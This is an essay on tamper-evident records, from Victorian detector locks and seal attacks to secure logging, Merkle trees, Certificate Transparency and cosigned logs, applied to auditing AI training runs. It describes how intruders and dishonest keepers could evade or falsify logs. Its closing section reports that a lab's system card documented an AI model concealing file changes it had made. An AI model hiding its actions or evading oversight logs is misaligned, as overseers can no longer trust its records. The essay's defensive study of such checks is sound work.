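### Notches and curtains

After 1851 Chubb mostly tried to make the lock harder to pick. The company first cut teeth into the stump and matching notches into the levers, so that steady pressure on the bolt pushed a tooth into a notch and jammed the mechanism. Tomlinson thought a skilled man could still learn enough from brief pressure to make a false key. The patent of November 1852 added many more false notches, shallow cuts that let the bolt move slightly, so the picker may think he has found the true gate. It also introduced the barrel and curtain, a revolving cover that closed the keyhole as the key turned and left little room for tools.

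False notches had already slowed Hobbs down on Bramah's challenge lock, which had no detector. The notches were on the lock's 18 sliding parts, and Hobbs took 51 hours, spread over 16 days, to open it in the summer of 1851.

Other makers made the same choice. Price writes that the new patents mainly aimed to defeat picking by feel, usually with false notches. He describes one attempt at wider detection, a set of levers by another maker that caught on an under-lift as well as an over-lift. Detecting an under-lift is hard because the true key also raises every lever through the lower positions before it reaches the correct one. The detector would have to ignore a low lever while the key was still turning and trip only when somebody pushed the bolt too early. A reliable version might have caught Hobbs, who pushed the bolt from the start, but it would probably also have been tripped by owners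 whose keys were slightly worn.

A lock that is harder to pick can improve the coverage of an unchanged detector, because the picker has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose he over-lifts a lever an average of once in every hundred movements. If he needs 20 movements to open the lock, the chance that he trips the detector at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With false notches he might need 200 movements, and the chance rises to about 87 percent.

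A detector still caught clumsy pickers and badly cut keys, so Encyclopaedia Britannica went too far in saying that Hobbs's method had made all such detectors "useless". The verdict holds for an expert picking the older locks. The same article judged the improved locks practically safe except in extraordinary circumstances, but warned that every great robbery involved such circumstances. It added that the clerks and servants whom owners had most reason to fear could measure a lock a little at a time over many visits. Chubb stopped using the detector lock as the main lock on cash safes around 1860, though government cabinets had it into the 1950s.

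### Six premises behind a detector

Somebody who relies on a detector usually reasons that if anyone had interfered, he would know. The reasoning holds only if six things are true:

1. Every interference triggers a trace.
2. The intruder cannot erase the trace.
3. The person who keeps the trace cannot falsify it.
4. The trace shows what happened.
5. Nothing happens outside the detector's reach.
6. Someone reads the trace in time to act.

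The argument fails if any one of its six premises is false. If each premise held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold at once only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶).

Chubb's lock did best at getting its record read in time. An owner could hardly overlook a key that would not turn, and because the tripped detector also held the bolt shut, he usually learned of the attempt while his property was still inside. Falsification was of little concern to a householder, who had nobody to deceive, but a dishonest clerk who held a bank's key could lie to the directors about what he found.

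The detector's trace was reasonably safe from someone with a bad key, but less safe from someone who had a good copy of the key or the right tool to erase it. Encyclopaedia Britannica describes how a picker could push a piece of watch-spring through the keyhole of a lock that Hobbs later designed, reach behind the bolt and hold back the part meant to block the bolt. A thin spring might have reset a Chubb detector in a similar way, at least where no guard plate blocked the spring.

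As an account of what happened, a jammed lock was very poor, since it neither identified the culprit nor counted his attempts.

The lock did not meet the other two premises. Hobbs opened the Westminster door without over-lifting a lever, which showed that interference did not always trigger a trace. The detector also covered only the keyhole, so it did not register a thief who came through the wall or slipped in while the owner had the door open.

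## Persistence: evidence an intruder cannot erase

A Chubb lock kept its record of an attempt inside the mechanism the picker was working on, so he might manage to erase it. Security seals have the same weakness, and Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos measured how easily an intruder can exploit it.

### Attacks on 244 seals

Johnston, Warner and colleagues report in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* that they defeated all 244 government and commercial seal designs they tested, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. In each test, a person well practiced in the attack worked alone with low-tech tools and could either reclose the original seal or replace it with a counterfeit.

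| Fastest attack on each seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. The correlation between a seal's price and the time it took to defeat was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1 percent of the variation. An extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, a later presentation by Johnston and Warner from Argonne National Laboratory, adds that technical sophistication was also a poor guide, with a correlation of 0.19. Nearly a fifth of the designs played a role in nuclear safeguards. The team had reached similar conclusions earlier in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston,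 Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), which describes 289 attacks and no seal that withstood them.

The times are for an attacker who has already prepared. The team often needed much longer to become proficient at an attack than to think of it, so a thief new to a seal would be slower. Attacks also succeed partly because of how people use seals, including careless inspection. The team knew of simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60 percent of the attacks, and these more often involved changing how people installed and inspected a seal than changing the seal itself.

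### Anti-evidence

Johnston thought the remaining problem was inherent in conventional seals, which store evidence of an intrusion where the intruder can reach it. His "anti-evidence" seal instead holds a secret, stored when the owner installs it, that indicates nobody has opened the container yet. Opening the container destroys the secret. As *Anti-Evidence Seals* explains, an inspector who finds the secret missing then knows about the intrusion. The intruder has no mark to remove, and a counterfeit seal is useless to him unless he knows the secret.

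The team's Time Trap, a prototype with about $8 worth of parts, sits inside the container with its screen blank. At the start it picks a random key between 1 and 65,535, and every minute it computes a two-letter code from the key and the time. When light reaches its sensor, the device erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.

Suppose a thief opens a crate at 02:00 and the owner opens it at 09:00. The owner sees 02:00. If nobody had touched the crate, he would see 09:00 and the correct code for that minute. The thief could leave a counterfeit that shows 09:00, but he would need the code for that minute, and the key that produces it no longer exists inside the crate. Each of the code's two letters comes from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes and a blind guess succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time. The code for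 02:00 doesn't help him much, because about 400 different keys would have produced it.

The owner must keep a copy of the key to check the code, and a thief who steals that copy can make a perfect counterfeit. The seal also has to detect the opening, and Johnston and Warner list "sneaking past the sensors" among the unsolved problems, along with battery life and false alarms. A flat battery erases the key just as an intrusion does, and the team concedes that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish the two. This is still safer than the detector in the Albuquerque lock, which failed silently.

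Johnston and colleagues rated the Time Trap's security as high, but they had designed the seals themselves, and they called their ratings speculation because none of the prototypes was a finished product. The argument against storing an alarm where an intruder can reach it is stronger than the evidence for any of these devices.

### Destroying the key after every entry

A log on a computer that an intruder may capture poses a similar problem. In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a solution that also depends on destroying a secret. Schneier and Kelsey worked out a similar scheme in detail in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

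Both schemes attach a tag, or message authentication code, to the entries. A tag is a short value calculated from some data and a secret key. It resembles a hash, except that nobody without the key can produce the right value for altered data. If the logging machine used one key throughout, an intruder would find it there and could retag the whole log. The machine therefore has to keep changing the key in a way that nobody can reverse.

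In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₁. For each new entry j, the logging machine does three things:

1. It hashes the entry together with the previous link, which ties each entry to all those before it: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ).
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag for that link: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
3. It derives the next key by hashing the current one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys Aⱼ.

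Anyone who has A₃ can compute A₄, A₅ and so on, but nobody can feasibly work backward from A₄ to A₃. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can recreate every key and check every tag. The full scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ, so an intruder cannot read the earlier entries either. Bellare and Yee's version changes the key after a set period, so entries within the same period share a key. Both schemes provide forward security, which means that stealing the current key does not help anyone forge entries made under earlier keys.

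The logging machine has one advantage over Johnston's seal, the Time Trap, which must detect an intruder before it can erase its key. The machine erases a key after every entry, whether or not anybody has broken in, so the old keys are already gone even if no sensor detects the intrusion.

The scheme depends on old keys really being gone, which Schneier and Kelsey assume. In practice, an instruction to overwrite a key may not erase it. Mishra and Sekar explain in *Sealing the Window* that a compiler, which translates source code for the machine, may remove the instruction because nothing reads the new value afterward. The operating system may also move a block of memory and leave the old copy behind. They took precautions against the first problem and considered the second too rare to be a serious concern. A routine backup could be worse. If an administrator saves an image of the machine's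 memory just after the third entry, the image contains A₄, and an intruder who finds it can derive every later key.

### A break-in after the fifth entry

Suppose a checkpoint server keeps such a log. Entry 4 records a login with an engineer's stolen password, and entry 5 records the program the intruder ran to gain administrator rights. He now controls the server and finds the key A₆ in its memory. By the time anyone inspects the log, it should contain ten entries. The table is for an inspector who has A₁ and checks every tag.

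| The intruder's plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Change entry 4 | Fails, because the new tag requires A₄ |
| Remove entry 4 and close the gap | Fails, because entry 5 is now in fourth place and its tag does not match A₄ |
| Invent an entry between 3 and 4 | Fails, because its tag also requires A₄ |
| Write false entries 6 to 10 | Succeeds, because A₆ yields all the later keys |
| Delete entries 4 and 5 and stop logging | Succeeds unless the inspector expects more than three entries |

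The last five entries are worthless as evidence, even if they are true. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect what a captured machine writes, because it writes whatever the intruder wants. The intruder might log a fake attack several hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when he arrived.

This is a serious gap for a developer worried about its model weights. The intruder in the example copies the weights after he has taken over the server, so the log can preserve a record of how he got in but not a reliable record of the theft. If he had obtained his rights in a way that the server didn't log, as Hobbs opened the Westminster door without tripping the detector, the first five entries would be intact but would not reveal the break-in.

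Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* shows that checking only the last tag is unsafe. Schneier and Kelsey let an auditor follow the chain of hashes himself and ask the trusted machine to confirm only that tag, reasoning that it authenticates every earlier entry. But an intruder who knows A₁₀ can rewrite entry 4, recompute the links from Y₄ to Y₁₀ and put a valid tag on the final one. The old tags on entries 4 and 5 no longer match, but the auditor will believe the false log until the trusted machine receives all of it and checks each tag.

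### Cutting off the end

Ma and Tsudik call the plan in the table's last row a truncation attack. It suits an intruder because the entries he most wants to remove are usually the latest ones. If he deletes entries 4 and 5, the remaining three are genuine and their tags are all valid.

The intruder cannot add entries after this, because the next one would have to be number 4 and he cannot tag it without A₄. The lack of new entries is suspicious only if somebody expects one. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a special closing record when it finishes a log, so an intruder who arrives later cannot delete anything before that record unnoticed. However, a log still in use has no closing record.

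The trusted machine will notice the loss if it knows how many entries there should be, or if the logging machine has to write entries at fixed times. Ma and Tsudik object that events happen irregularly and that a fixed rate wastes the machine's capacity. A compromise would be to log events as they happen and add an empty entry every minute. If the intruder cuts the log at 03:12 and the owner looks at it at 09:00, 348 of these empty entries will be missing. Johnston and Warner use the same idea for live monitoring. Their system occasionally sends an "all OK" value that only the owner can predict. If an intruder blocks this signal, he leaves a gap that the owner can notice, whereas a blocked alarm looks the same as no alarm.

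The owner still has to interpret the gap, because a crash also stops the log. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) point out in *HARDLOG* that a crash can destroy a tag or an entry that was still in memory, so that a log nobody tampered with fails its check. The owner then has the same problem as an office whose clerks keep jamming its detector lock. If servers crash every week, he may blame another crash when a log stops at 03:12.

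Ma and Tsudik proposed a more direct remedy in 2008. Their logging machine folds each new tag into a single running tag and erases the individual ones. If it uses a hash, the running tag T becomes H(T ‖ Zⱼ) after entry j. In the example, the intruder finds only the running tag for all five entries. To pass off the first three as the whole log, he needs the running tag from after entry 3, which the logging machine has overwritten. He could delete the entire log, but the trusted machine has a record that the log existed.

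With a single tag, however, one altered character makes the whole log fail verification without showing which entry is wrong. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) therefore save a copy of the running tag from time to time, so that an auditor can narrow down where the log was first altered. They encrypt these copies because an intruder could otherwise delete the latest entries and restore an old running tag to match.

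### Tampering before the tag

All these schemes protect an entry only from the moment the machine tags it. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder could exploit the delay between an event and its tagging. Researchers had treated the two as simultaneous for about twenty years.

On Linux, which most servers run, the kernel (the core of the operating system) creates a record when a program asks to do something such as open a file, and puts the record in a queue. A separate logging program later takes the record from the queue, and only then can it add a tag. According to Paccagnella and colleagues, this takes 25 to 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gains full control of the machine within that time can remove the records of his break-in from the queue, and every later check will still succeed because no tag covered them.

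The researchers demonstrated the attack with two publicly known software flaws. One let them run commands on the machine from outside, and the other gave them administrator rights. Exploiting the flaws in sequence produced 176 log records, and the researchers' tool intercepted records from the queue before the logger could secure them. The delay before records are secured grows when the machine is busy, so an intruder can lengthen it by generating a flood of activity first.

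The KennyLoggings defense moves the tagging into the kernel. The kernel computes the tag as soon as it creates the record, replaces the key, and then puts the record and tag in the queue together. This adds 340 nanoseconds per record. Programs that generate many log entries ran 8 to 11 percent slower.

Mishra and Sekar later found much higher overhead when they tested KennyLoggings and a successor, QuickLog2, under heavier loads. On one processor core, the systems slowed the test programs by a factor of about six to ten, and on eight cores the overhead reached roughly 3,000 percent. The standard Linux logger underneath caused some of this, but most came from the tagging, because the cores had to take turns. With workloads as light as those in the original papers, Mishra and Sekar measured overheads near 10 percent, consistent with the original figures. One of those workloads produced only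 about 4,000 records a second, whereas busy servers can produce hundreds of thousands.

Under such loads the loggers also drop records. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 98 percent in existing tamper-evident systems. The tags are little help to an investigator if the record he needs never reached the log, and an intruder might overload the machine on purpose to cause this. In KennyLoggings, a single lost record also puts the keys out of sync, so every later record fails its check even though nobody has altered it.

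Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, had designed QuickLog2 to fix other weaknesses of KennyLoggings. To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance and keeps them in 3.2 megabytes of kernel memory. An intruder may be able to steal some of these keys before he controls the machine and use them to forge entries not yet written. QuickLog2 keeps only 48 bytes of secret material and uses a running tag, which also stops truncation.

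Two more recent systems have considerably lower overhead. Both run as small programs that Linux can load into its kernel without changes to the kernel itself. Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, gives each processor core its own key and running tag so that the cores don't wait for one another. In stress tests it was 10 to 25 times faster than earlier loggers and lost almost no records. Mishra and Sekar's WinSeal numbers the records and assigns each number its own key, so if one record is lost, the next can still be checked. With tagging, its total overhead was 15 percent under loads that had severely impaired the older systems.

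A tag reveals that someone has deleted an entry but does not restore it. If the intruder in the example erases the whole log, the owner knows that somebody broke in, much as he would from a jammed lock, but he doesn't know how they did it or which files they touched. Mishra and Sekar observe that he must then assume the worst about everything on the machine. They see deterrence as the main benefit of tags, since an intruder may choose to leave entries that might go unread rather than delete them and make discovery certain.

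### Write-once storage

To prevent deletion, the machine must write its log to something it cannot erase. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker through a Californian laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to one of them for this purpose. Companies can also buy write-once drives.

Ahmad and colleagues describe several drawbacks of these drives. They are slow if the machine saves each record separately. In tests of three kinds of connection, storage devices handled 41 to 78 times as much data per second in large batches as in small pieces. Loggers therefore save records in batches, and an intruder can attack a batch that has not yet been saved. Someone on site has to replace a full drive. An administrator reading the log remotely has to request it through the machine's operating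 system, and if an intruder controls that system, the administrator cannot be sure the data came from the drive.

HardLog is a separate small computer that plugs into the server and accepts new records but does not let the server change old ones. Before the server starts a program or changes a user's permissions, which most attacks have to do at some point, it must wait until all records so far are on the device. Records of routine events, such as reading a file, reach the device within 15 milliseconds. An administrator can retrieve or delete old records through an encrypted connection that the server cannot imitate. With HardLog, the server ran 6.3 percent slower on average.

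In 2022 the known attack on log queues needed a few hundred milliseconds, far longer than HardLog's window of 15. Mishra and Sekar have since timed 15 published methods of gaining administrator rights on Linux, and the three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger. These three would not necessarily all beat HardLog, because an attack that starts a program forces the waiting records onto the device first. An intruder would need a flaw that he could exploit through routine events alone. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such flaws may exist but consider them rare.

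HardLog also depends on assumptions that an adversary may violate. The server must be uncompromised when logging begins, nobody can physically tamper with the device, and the device's software must have no flaw that an intruder can exploit from the server. Like any write-once store, it preserves false entries along with true ones. It needs extra hardware and a modified kernel, which may be why it has remained a prototype. Microsoft's *Hardlog* code has been in a read-only archive since 1 August 2025.

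Other researchers have tried to make protected storage cheaper or faster. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues built Socarrat, a write-once device that looks to a computer like an ordinary USB disk and costs about €100. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues designed OmniLog, which moves records into a protected part of the server's processor before the operating system can alter them. They found that earlier protected loggers were too inefficient to record the vast majority of attack events, so those events would have been missing even from a log that nobody could erase.

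WinSeal avoids special hardware by sending records to a second computer that only accepts additions. Most records arrive within 5 milliseconds, faster than any of the attacks Mishra and Sekar timed. If the network fails for a minute, the records wait on the server. An intruder can delete them there but cannot hide the deletion, because WinSeal has already tagged them. Mishra and Sekar say that Nitro, which they regard as a rival, leaves records exposed to deletion about a thousand times longer. But Nitro was not designed to prevent deletion, and it had the lower overhead, at 6 percent.

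Speed matters much less for the record of a training run. A server that guards weights may have to log hundreds of thousands of events a second, but a run saves a checkpoint only occasionally, and the hash of even a 1,863 GiB checkpoint is only 32 bytes. The training software could send each hash to a second machine and wait for a reply before continuing, with almost no delay. Schneier and Kelsey said that anyone with a reliable connection to a trusted machine should send the entries there and would not need their scheme. An outside intruder who captured the training cluster could not change the hashes already sent, but a developer that ran both machines could.

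## Independence: logs whose keeper may be the adversary

Forward security protects old entries from somebody who breaks in later, but not from a keeper who is dishonest from the start. A developer that runs both the training cluster and the trusted machine holds the first key, A₁, and can derive every later one. To change entry 4, it can write a new one, recompute all the links and tags that follow, and give an inspector a log that passes every check. Signing the log doesn't help, because the developer also holds the signing key.

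Chubb's lock offers no answer, because Chubb assumed that the owner was honest and wanted to know about any attempt.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made the opposite assumption, that nobody can trust the machine that writes and signs the log. Clients send events to this machine, the keeper. After each event, the keeper signs and returns a short value that commits it to the entire log so far, and the client immediately passes this value to the auditors. The keeper can still change its own files, but it cannot recall the values already sent, and an auditor who holds one can demand proof that the log still agrees with it. At least one auditor has to be honest, and auditors have to check the values, since a keeper that knows nobody will audit a particular value can change the entries behind it without being caught.

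### A tree with eight entries

In an ordinary hash chain, an auditor who wants to check one old entry against the latest link needs everything in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until one hash is left. For a log with eight entries it looks like this, where N(3–4) is the hash that covers entries 3 and 4:

```
                  N(1–8)
               /          \
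         N(1–4)            N(5–8)
         /    \            /    \
    N(1–2)  N(3–4)    N(5–6)  N(7–8)
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The two lowest levels on the path from entry 4 are

N(4) = H(0 ‖ entry 4)  and  N(3–4) = H(1 ‖ N(3) ‖ N(4)).

The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes the hash of an entry from the hash of two other hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other. The top hash, N(1–8), depends on every entry. The keeper signs this hash together with the number of entries and the time.

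Suppose entry 4 contains the hash of a checkpoint, and an auditor with the signed top hash wants proof that the entry is in the log. The keeper sends him the hashes N(3), N(1–2) and N(5–8). The auditor hashes entry 4 himself and combines the result with N(3) to get N(3–4). He combines that with N(1–2) to get N(1–4), and then with N(5–8) to get a top hash. If it matches the signed one, entry 4 is in the log at that position. The keeper cannot feasibly make a different entry produce the signed hash. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30.

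Another proof shows that the log has only grown. Say the auditor kept the top hash from an earlier visit, when there were six entries:

old top hash = H(1 ‖ N(1–4) ‖ N(5–6)).

The keeper now sends N(1–4), N(5–6) and N(7–8). The auditor combines the first two and compares the result with the old top hash. He then combines N(5–6) with N(7–8), combines N(1–4) with that result, and compares the final hash with the new top hash. Both calculations use the same N(1–4) and N(5–6), so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. If the keeper had changed entry 4 between the visits, the two top hashes would require different values of N(1–4), and no proof could pass both checks.

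*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the tree and its proofs in this form for logs of website certificates. Crosby and Wallach's original differs slightly in how it treats a tree that is not yet full.

### What the proofs cost

Crosby and Wallach tested their design on events from 13 of their department's servers, replaying the events until the log held 80 million entries. A proof that a randomly chosen entry was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Proofs that entries had only been added to the log took 1.2 to 2.5 kilobytes.

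The prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one core of an ordinary processor and spent 83 percent of its time on signatures. With another processor to do the signing, it could have added 10,500 a second. It produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered over the disk. The tree roughly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to the 14 gigabytes of events.

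A training run would need far less. If a developer logged one hash a minute for 90 days, the log would have 129,600 entries, and an inclusion proof would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. It is harder to find auditors whom the developer does not control and to make sure they compare what they see.

### The split view

The proofs do not stop a keeper from building two trees and showing them to different auditors, an attack called a split view. Suppose a developer shows its national regulator a log in which entry 5 records a routine training run, and shows a foreign regulator a log in which entry 5 records a run on forbidden data. Each regulator receives signed top hashes and valid proofs. Both could audit the developer for years without finding a fault, as long as the developer never shows either regulator the other's version.

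The regulators would discover it as soon as they compared top hashes for the same number of entries, because the two hashes would differ. The developer could not deny having issued them, since both carry its signature.

If one regulator is the only reader, the developer gains nothing from a split view. The regulator can save the top hash at each visit and, at the next, demand a proof that entries have only been added since. This exposes any change to the entries the saved hash covers. Split views become a problem when several parties rely on the log, such as regulators in different countries, customers or insurers.

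Half a dozen regulators could compare top hashes by telephone, but this is harder for large numbers of strangers. *Fortress* (2026) explores whether users could rely on people they already deal with, such as their contacts in a messaging app. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that network equipment collect the top hashes passing through it. Neither this nor any other method of comparing hashes afterward can help a reader whose connection the attacker controls. An inspector using a developer's network on its premises has this problem until he leaves.

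The keeper can also publish its top hashes somewhere it cannot change them. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper. A 32-byte hash fits on one or two lines, and the keeper cannot recall every printed copy. With weekly publication, the keeper still has up to a week to rewrite its latest entries. The method works only if readers check their version of the log against the printed hash. Someone must also demand proof that each week's log extends the last one, because the hashes alone do not show this.

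### Certificate Transparency

The web already has a large system of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate from a certification authority, an organization that browsers trust to check who controls a website. There are hundreds of authorities, and a careless or dishonest one could give an impostor a certificate for the bank. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to put their certificates in public logs, where the bank can find any it did not request. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, cite the case of Symantec, an authority whose rogue certificates were discovered this way.

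A certificate authority sends the details of a certificate to a log before issuing it. The log returns a signed promise to add them to its Merkle tree, usually within 24 hours, and the authority includes this promise in the certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require promises from at least two logs that they trust. Other organizations, called monitors, download the entries, check that no log has changed or removed earlier ones, and look for suspicious certificates.

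A log's promise to include a certificate is weaker than an inclusion proof. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that requiring proofs would have made websites wait for the log to publish its next tree. With one tree a day, the average wait would have been 12 hours, while websites were used to getting certificates in seconds. Because browsers accept promises instead, a dishonest certificate authority and two dishonest logs can together produce a certificate that browsers accept but monitors never see.

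A browser could ask the log for an inclusion proof later, but this would tell the log which site its user had visited. None of the browsers that Treitz and Künnemann examined asks for one. Browsers also do not compare top hashes, because they have no practical way to find and contact each other. Laurie and colleagues accept that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Chrome partly makes up for this by checking a small random sample of certificates with a monitor that Google runs. If it checks each with probability p, and an attacker uses n rogue certificates against participating users, the chance of catching at least one is

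1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 1 percent, an attacker who targets a hundred users has a 63 percent chance of being caught, but one who targets a single user has only a 1 percent chance. A developer may need to falsify only one important entry, so occasional sampling would be a poor way to audit a training log.

Treitz and Künnemann used Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols, to work out who must be honest for Certificate Transparency to reliably identify a dishonest authority. Without extra checks, the logs must be honest. For the certificates that Chrome checks, the logs need not be honest, but Google's monitor must be. Comparing top hashes can expose a log that presents a split view, but it does not show whether the authority also cheated, because the monitor does not see the certificate. Similarly, two conflicting top hashes from an AI developer would prove that it broke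 the rules without revealing what it was hiding.

In 2026, the logs still follow either the original specification, RFC 6962 (2013), or a newer design based partly on the Go programming language's log of software packages. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) describes the newer design. Laurie and colleagues wrote RFC 9162 (2021) to replace the original specification, but Treitz and Künnemann know of nobody who has adopted it.

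### Certificates that need a cosigner

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, has each certification authority keep its own log. The authority adds a certificate's details to the log, then asks outside cosigners to check that entries have only been added and to sign the log's new state. The finished certificate contains an inclusion proof and the cosigners' signatures. A browser that requires these signatures rejects any certificate that the authority has not logged.

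The draft was partly a response to the size of quantum-resistant signatures. One takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a current signature, so a certificate containing several would be bulky. The new arrangement also resembles an AI developer's log more closely than the old one does, because the organization under suspicion writes the log itself and outsiders only check it.

*Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, April 2026) described the Chrome team's tentative plan to require a signature from the authority and another from a separate organization that keeps a copy of the log. Google (2026) intends to invite existing log operators to help launch the first public certificates of this kind in early 2027 and to admit more authorities later that year.

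### How many cosigners must be honest

A cosigner, which engineers usually call a witness, stores the last top hash it signed and signs a new one only if it receives a valid proof that the new log extends the old one. It does not need to interpret the entries, so the same cosigner can serve many unrelated logs. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev points out that a single cosigner is enough to establish that a log has only grown. Ruling out a split view usually takes several, because the keeper could show different versions to different cosigners.

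Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, worked out how many. Suppose there are N cosigners, up to F of them are dishonest, and readers accept a top hash only if it has signatures from Q of them. To create a split view, the keeper needs Q signatures on each of two conflicting top hashes. The two groups of signers must have at least 2Q − N members in common. An honest cosigner never signs both versions, so the attack fails if

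2Q − N > F.

With ten cosigners, three of them dishonest, readers should demand seven signatures. Any two groups of seven then share at least four members, of whom at least one is honest. If readers demanded only six, the groups might share just two members, and both could be dishonest. In general, when F of the N cosigners may be dishonest and N = 3F + 1, readers need 2F + 1 signatures.

Readers could instead require every cosigner to sign, and then one honest cosigner would be enough. But any cosigner could then stop the log by refusing to sign or going offline. If training had to wait for the log, a single broken server could halt a very expensive run. Otherwise, the wait is short. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' simulations, a top hash collected enough signatures in 0.3 to 3.1 seconds.

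The calculation assumes that someone can estimate F, which is difficult if the cosigners have something in common. According to transparency.dev, custodians around the world hold 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, built to sign the top hashes of several logs. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, and transparency.dev calls for more independent organizations to take part. A flaw in the shared software could make all 15 cosigners unreliable at once. An AI developer's cosigners would similarly provide less assurance if they all rented computers from the developer's main investor or depended on the developer for their income.

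Independent cosigners were still scarce in 2026. transparency.dev described Google's production cosigner as in preparation, although test versions were running. Geomys also offers a test service, which *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns may well run into bugs.

### What outsiders must see

A cosigner that sees only hashes cannot tell whether anybody will be able to read the entries. The developer could get an eight-entry log signed and then refuse to show entry 5, blaming a disk failure. Auditors would know that entry 5 existed but not what it contained.

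Benjamin and colleagues therefore distinguish cosigners that check only consistency from mirrors, which also keep a copy of the log. A mirror costs more to run, but if readers require its signature, the keeper has to give the mirror each entry before they will accept it. Meiklejohn and colleagues' proof that split views are impossible also relies on an honest mirror.

AI developers are unlikely to let outsiders copy their datasets and checkpoints. They could instead keep the files for an inspector and give the mirror only hashes, with random data mixed into each so that nobody could work out a short entry by guessing. The hashes could show whether a file the developer produced later was the original. The mirror could not restore a file the developer had deleted, so the rules would have to treat a missing file as a violation.

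Cosigning also helps an inspector who has to use the developer's network. If he brings the cosigners' public keys with him, he can check their signatures without contacting anyone. The developer could still show him an old top hash with genuine signatures, so he also needs to check its timestamp.

### What the keeper can still do

Suppose the cosigners and the mirror are honest, and the developer controls everything inside its building. The developer cannot change or remove an entry they have already signed without leaving evidence, but it still has several other options.

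| The developer's plan | What outsiders find |
|---|---|
| Never log a training run | Nothing, because the proofs cover only what is in the log |
| Log a false description of the data | An entry that passes every check |
| Wait until the results are in before logging | A late entry, if there was a deadline |
| Log a hash and withhold the file | A hash with no file to match |
| Keep a second log that nobody knows about | Nothing, unless somebody thinks to look for it |

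Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate, because browsers reject certificates that lack the required promises or signatures. Model weights work just as well whether or not the developer has logged the run that produced them. A cloud company could refuse to run weights without an inclusion proof, but a developer with its own computers could run them there instead.

False entries are also harder to catch than in Certificate Transparency, where a bank knows which certificates it requested. Often only the developer knows what happened during training. Crosby and Wallach had to trust their clients to report each event correctly, and here the client and the keeper are the same company. Cosigners don't solve this problem, because they don't judge whether the entries are true. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people can easily think they have verified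 a log after doing only some of the checks.

A delay in logging could let the developer finish a run, see how the model turned out, and only then decide which version of events to log. Certificate logs have a similar window. Laurie and colleagues calculate that if a log may take 24 hours to add an entry, a rogue certificate can be in use for up to 48 hours before auditors can see it. A developer that had to submit every checkpoint's hash within an hour would have much less time to rewrite the record of its run. But a signed hash shows only that the data existed by a certain time, and the developer might have prepared the data weeks earlier. To rule this out, an entry would have to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's top hash from an unrelated log.

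The developer can get two conflicting versions of the log signed if it corrupts enough of the cosigners. With ten cosigners and a threshold of seven, it needs four accomplices, who sign both versions. It shows one version to three of the honest cosigners and the other to the remaining three, so each version receives seven signatures. Two readers given different versions would still discover the fraud if they compared their top hashes. Even if all ten cosigners were corrupt, a reader who had kept an old top hash could detect changes to the entries it covered, because the cosigners' signatures do not help the developer forge a consistency proof.

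Honest keepers can also produce records that look suspicious. IPng Networks, which runs certificate logs, retired one in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into the tree for two of its more than four million entries. It could not correct them, because that would have changed the top hash, just as tampering does. Benjamin and colleagues mention that an authority might lose some of its records and then sign two inconsistent versions by mistake. Conflicting top hashes therefore prove that the keeper broke the rules, but not that it meant to. A regulator would need a way to replace a damaged log without letting a developer discard inconvenient entries and blame a bug.

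### When the keeper is an AI model

An AI model that administers a developer's computers could have as much control over the log as the staff do. At least one laboratory's system card documents a model concealing changes it had made to files.

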